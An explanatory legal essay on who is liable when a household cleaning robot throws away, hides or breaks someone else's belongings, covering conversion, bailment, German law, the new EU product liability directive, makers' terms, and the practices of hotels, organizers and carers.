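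Conversion is the more serious wrong of treating another person's thing as one's own. LawTeacher defines it in English law as an intentional dealing with goods that is "seriously inconsistent" with someone else's possession or right to immediate possession. In *Fouldes v Willoughby* (1841), a ferryman led a passenger's two horses off his boat. This was not conversion, because he only wanted them off and claimed no right over them. Putting Ines's mug in the sink is similar because it involves no claim to the mug.

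Throwing the mug away is conversion, even if the person honestly thought it was their own. The *Restatement* gives the example of someone who takes another diner's hat from a restaurant by mistake. If he notices on the pavement and takes it back, he has not converted it. If he keeps it for three months, or the wind blows it down an open manhole, he has converted it and owes the owner its value. His mistake is equally innocent in each case, so the outcome depends on whether the owner soon gets the hat back. This is a legal reason, in addition to the practical ones, for a robot to prefer reversible moves.

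A hidden mug falls between these cases. The House of Lords held in *The Owners of the Steamship Mediana v The Owners, Master and Crew* (1900) that an owner can claim damages when a thing is "taken away so that it cannot be used at all", whatever the owner was going to do with it. Lord Halsbury said that someone who took a chair from his room for a year could not reduce the damages by showing that he had plenty of other chairs. Ines could therefore claim for a month without her mug even though the cupboard is full of mugs, but she would get very little.

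A Michigan case shows how the law treats a family member who discards things for the owner's good. David Werking moved in with his parents after a divorce. After he left ten months later, he discovered that his pornography collection was missing. According to the Associated Press, his father told him by email, "I did you a big favor getting rid of all this stuff." The parents argued that they had been entitled to act as his landlords, an argument Maya might also make about Ines. Pique Newsmagazine reports that the judge found no legal authority for the idea that "landlords can destroy property that they dislike".

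The parents had to pay $30,441, an expert's valuation of the collection, and $14,500 to their son's attorney. They could have owed more, since Michigan law allows triple damages if someone converts property to their "own use", as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Man Wins Suit vs. Parents Who Threw Away His Porn Collection* explains. This can include destroying something because one believes it is harmful, according to case law that FindLaw quotes from the ruling. Someone who has a robot clear out a relative's clutter could face the same claim.

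### Things in someone's care

Bailment arises when a person takes charge of something that belongs to someone else, as a dry cleaner does. That person, the bailee, must take reasonable care of it. If it disappears, the bailee has to prove that they took reasonable care, whereas normally the owner would have to prove carelessness. According to LawTeacher, a 1977 Act in England made bailees liable for conversion if they wrongfully lose or destroy goods.

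Ines's mug stays in her possession while it is on the shared table, so Maya is not its bailee. Maya may become one if her robot puts the mug in a holding box that Maya controls. The 1977 Act lets bailees dispose of uncollected goods only by selling them, normally after notifying the owner, and they owe the owner the proceeds minus the costs. It would be hard to defend having the robot throw the mug away after 30 days without telling Ines.

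### Maya, the maker or the cleaning company

If Maya points at the mug and tells the robot to throw it away, she has discarded it herself, using the robot as a tool. If she only says "Tidy the table", the case is harder, because conversion requires an intentional dealing with the goods and she may not have known the mug was there. Ines could argue that Maya intended the robot to discard anything it classified as rubbish. Otherwise, Ines would have to show that Maya was careless, for example because the robot had thrown away a mug the week before and Maya still let it tidy the table unsupervised.

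A human cleaner who threw away the mug on Maya's orders would be liable along with her, even if the cleaner believed the mug was Maya's. An employer is also liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Neither rule applies to a robot, because it cannot be sued and is nobody's employee. The maker is therefore liable only for its own failings in designing or selling the robot.

A company that sends a robot with a remote operator is closer to an ordinary cleaning firm. If the operator throws away the mug, the company is responsible as the operator's employer. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that, according to the chief executive of Tau Robotics, the San Francisco service described earlier, a human operator and AI jointly control each humanoid. It may therefore be hard to establish whether the operator or the AI made a mistake.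 But Tau records the whole visit on video, lets supervisors view it if someone complains, and keeps service records, including anything that went wrong, for seven years.

Such records would help Ines, because the parties to these disputes may agree that somebody moved the things but disagree about the loss. In one case before the Supreme Court of Jamaica, both sides agreed that the defendant had removed a student's property from the room where she lodged, but the defendant denied that the student had lost anything as a result.

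Ines may have a claim against the company even though she has no contract with it. In *Morris v C W Martin & Sons*, an English case from the 1960s, a woman gave her mink stole to a furrier, who sent it to a cleaning company, where an employee stole it. The cleaning company was liable to her as a bailee although she had dealt only with the furrier. But that company had taken the fur away, whereas a robot that cleans in the home usually leaves things in the occupants' possession, especially if an adult has to be there. Tau does not accept keys, lockboxes or door codes, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026).

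### The same mug in Germany

Maya has a defence under German law that she would not have under the common law. Under section 823 of the German Civil Code, someone who damages another person's property owes damages only if they acted intentionally or carelessly, so Maya would not have to pay for the mug if she had good reason to think it was hers. If the mug was undamaged and Maya had taken it without Ines's consent, Ines could still demand it back, whether or not Maya was at fault.

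The code also puts restoring things ahead of paying for them. Section 249 requires the person liable to bring about the situation that would have existed without the wrong, which for a hidden mug means finding it and putting it back. The law allows money for hurt feelings only in listed cases, which do not include the loss of a grandmother's mug.

In German law, making a thing unusable can count as injury to property even if the thing is undamaged. The Federal Court of Justice decided in 1970 that the collapse of a canal bank had injured a shipowner's property by trapping the ship for months, because the ship could not be used at all. A robot that leaves a mug on top of a wardrobe for an afternoon causes too trivial a loss of use to count, but one that puts a laptop where nobody can find it for a month might injure the owner's property.

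### The new European product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage that defective products cause, even without proof that they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Software and robots that contain it both count as products. The person who suffers the damage doesn't have to be the buyer, so Ines can claim even though Maya bought the robot.

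The directive compensates for death and injury, for the destruction or corruption of private data, and for "damage to, or destruction of, any property". The exceptions are the defective product itself and property that people use exclusively for work. If Tom also watches films on his work laptop, it is included. Under the old directive, which still governs robots already on the market, property claims have a threshold of €500. The new one has none, so a mug isn't too cheap. (In Great Britain, which is outside the EU, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still excludes property claims of £275 or less.)

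No court has yet applied this wording, but it seems to give the following results.

| What the robot does | Does the directive treat it as damage? |
|---|---|
| Drops Ines's mug, which breaks | Yes |
| Puts the mug where she can't find it | Probably not, since the mug is intact |
| Bins the mug, and the lorry crushes it | Yes |
| Bins the receipt, so she can't return the coat | Yes, probably including the lost refund |
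| Leaves the receipt in a drawer until the shop's deadline has passed | Probably not |
| Takes Leo's model apart | Unclear, since every brick is intact |
| Leaves Tom's letter face up in the hall | No |

Ines loses the same amount whether a receipt is destroyed or left safe in a drawer. The directive covers all material losses that result from damage to property, which can include the lost refund if the receipt is destroyed. If the receipt is safe in a drawer, no property has been damaged and the lost refund is a purely economic loss. The directive's introductory recitals state that neither a purely economic loss nor an infringement of privacy triggers liability by itself.

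Ines must also show that the robot was defective, which means that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. A gripper that drops mugs is plainly defective. If a robot grips perfectly but throws away the wrong thing, the maker can argue that it tidied badly but was not unsafe, which would make the dispute a matter for the contract of sale. Ines seems to have the better argument. The directive protects property as well as people, so a robot that destroys belongings during ordinary tidying is unsafe for that property. Courts must also consider foreseeable use and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning.

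Several rules would help Ines prove her claim. If it is plausible, the maker must disclose relevant evidence, which could include the robot's logs, and a court presumes a defect if the maker refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a later software update under its control. Maya's careless instruction does not reduce what the maker owes Ines, though Ines's own carelessness can.

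The directive also applies to some cleaning companies. A "manufacturer" includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and the directive covers products first used commercially in the EU even if they haven't been sold. A cleaning company that built its own robots and sent them into homes in Munich would therefore be liable as their manufacturer. National law would still govern mistakes by a remote operator.

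### Safety rules

Ines could also rely on a presumption if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. No such rule appears to cover a mug thrown in the bin. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal-care robots, covers "mobile servant robots" that handle objects in the home. Its 2014 edition deals mainly with hazards to people, such as collisions. It also covers damage to pets and property where appropriate, but doesn't consider who owns them.

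The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 2027, has a similar scope. It sets health and safety requirements for machines, including protection for domestic animals and property "where appropriate". It excludes many household appliances because separate EU rules on electrical and radio equipment already cover them. Those rules also protect property against hazards such as fire, but a robot could comply with all of these requirements and still throw away receipts its owner wants to keep.

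New proposals have much the same focus. KQED reports on a plan for a California county to require permits for commercial humanoid robots. Mueller, the official behind it, hopes the resulting data will help the county evaluate risks such as job losses, fires and other safety issues.

### What makers and services put in their terms

In its manual for the Saros Z70, a robot vacuum with an arm, Roborock tells users to move "unstable, fragile, valuable, or hazardous items" before the robot starts, including glass, porcelain and medicines. It also tells them to remove loose items from the floor, even though the arm is there to pick up such items. The user bears any loss from improper use, and Roborock also disclaims liability for indirect and consequential damage to the extent the law allows.

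If the arm knocked over Ines's porcelain mug, Roborock could point out that Maya should have moved it. Under the new directive, no contract can exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. But courts must consider instructions when they decide how much safety people can expect, so a warning may still help the maker. How much it helps should depend on whether people could realistically follow it. Owners can feasibly clear all their valuables off the floor, but a robot meant to clear the table is of little use if they have to clear it first.

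1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) for its humanoid robot NEO limit the company's total liability to the customer's deposit. That limit may not apply if a delivered robot breaks something, because buyers must accept separate terms of sale when they purchase it. Hello Robot's *Terms of Sale* for the Stretch 4, a research robot that is not for use in homes, go further. They disclaim all responsibility for property damage as far as the law permits, and they require buyers to reimburse the company for claims that arise from what the buyers did with the robot. A reimbursement clause like that in a home robot's contract would not stop Ines from suing the maker, but Maya might have to reimburse the maker for the claim.

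Tau's terms are more useful to people who did not book the visit. The Gadgeteer reports that anyone present can stop the robot at any point. The customer then loses the $30 unless Tau decides to refund it. If Ines were at home, she could protect her mug this way, but Maya might lose the $30. Customers can also mark rooms, areas or objects as off-limits, and Tau gives the operator these instructions beforehand. Ines is not the customer, so she would have to ask Maya to list her things.

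Platforms for human cleaners also expect customers to protect their own valuables. Homeaglow covers theft and damage only if the customer secured all valuables before the cleaning and reports the claim within 30 days, and it does not cover lost cash. That deadline could pass before the owner notices that something is missing. By comparison, the three-year limit for claims under the directive starts only once the injured person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable.

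Insurance could pay for some losses without a lawsuit. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*, reported in October that Tokio Marine HCC International and the broker Adrian Flux were launching what they call the UK's first household policy for domestic humanoids. A household considering such a policy should check whether it covers a lodger's belongings, and whether it covers missing items as well as broken ones.

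### Hotel rooms

Hotel housekeepers commonly follow the rule of throwing away only what the guest has put in the bin. They leave a crumpled receipt on the desk, even if it looks like rubbish. A robot can follow this rule without knowing what the receipt is worth, because the rule depends only on what the guest did with it. The rule works less well in a family kitchen, where one person may have put another's receipt in the bin.

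Hotels typically log what guests leave behind, with the room and date, and keep the items for a fixed period. A household robot could do the same with a holding box, and could probably keep the record more reliably than busy staff do. An occupant could also switch on a no-entry zone for an afternoon, much as a hotel guest hangs a do-not-disturb sign on the door.

An English hotel must generally pay for guests' lost or damaged belongings even if it was not at fault. If it displays the required notice, its liability is limited to £50 per article and £100 per guest, unless the hotel or its staff caused the loss through neglect. A robot maker could similarly pay small claims, such as for a broken mug, without arguing over whether the robot was defective. This would suit such claims much better than a court case would.

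### Professional organizers

Professional organizers help people sort and reduce their belongings, and their usual working rule is that the client decides what to discard. An organizer may ask when the client last wore a coat, but does not donate it without the client's agreement. A robot can follow this rule by sorting things into piles and leaving the final decision to a person.

The rule is harder to apply if the client is not the owner. Maya may be paying, but a careful organizer would not let her throw out Tom's old shoes while he was at work. The organizer might notice that she had lowered her voice, or suggest leaving the shoes until the evening. A robot can't rely on noticing such signs, so it needs an explicit rule that the owner must agree before anything is thrown out.

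Organizers also see much of their clients' private lives. The ethics code of NAPO, the American professional association, requires members to keep client information confidential and not to use it for their own benefit. Tau promises not to sell customers' data, but its terms give it a perpetual licence to its training footage, in which faces are unblurred. An organizer who filmed clients' drawers to train a replacement would breach the code unless the clients had agreed. Maya can agree for herself when she books, but not really for Ines, whose post may appear in the footage.

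### Care workers

Care workers often handle belongings that the owners can't easily check on. In the United States, home health agencies in the public Medicare programme must treat patients' property with respect and investigate complaints that staff have misappropriated it. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that they can't. So a carer may not throw out a client's newspapers just because keeping them seems foolish, and a family's robot shouldn't either.

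AARP, the American organization for older people, describes a cleaning company that meets clients before a first big clean to hear their needs and concerns, then adapts its plan to them. A robot could similarly begin with a tour of the home, as long as it heard from all the occupants, not just the one who set up the account.

Respect is harder to transfer from human carers to robots. A good carer who finds an embarrassing letter puts it back and never mentions it, and may let a client tell the story of a photograph before dusting it. Designers can turn the carer's discretion about the letter into a rule against displaying private papers, but letting the client talk depends on recognising that the dusting can wait.

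Human workers are careful largely because mistakes have consequences for them. A cleaner who throws away a ring may lose the job, the reference and possibly a court case, and so has a personal reason to ask whose ring it is, even when the person paying says to bin it. A robot has nothing to lose, so its maker or the cleaning company must have a reason to make it ask. They will have one only if they expect to pay for the loss when it doesn't.
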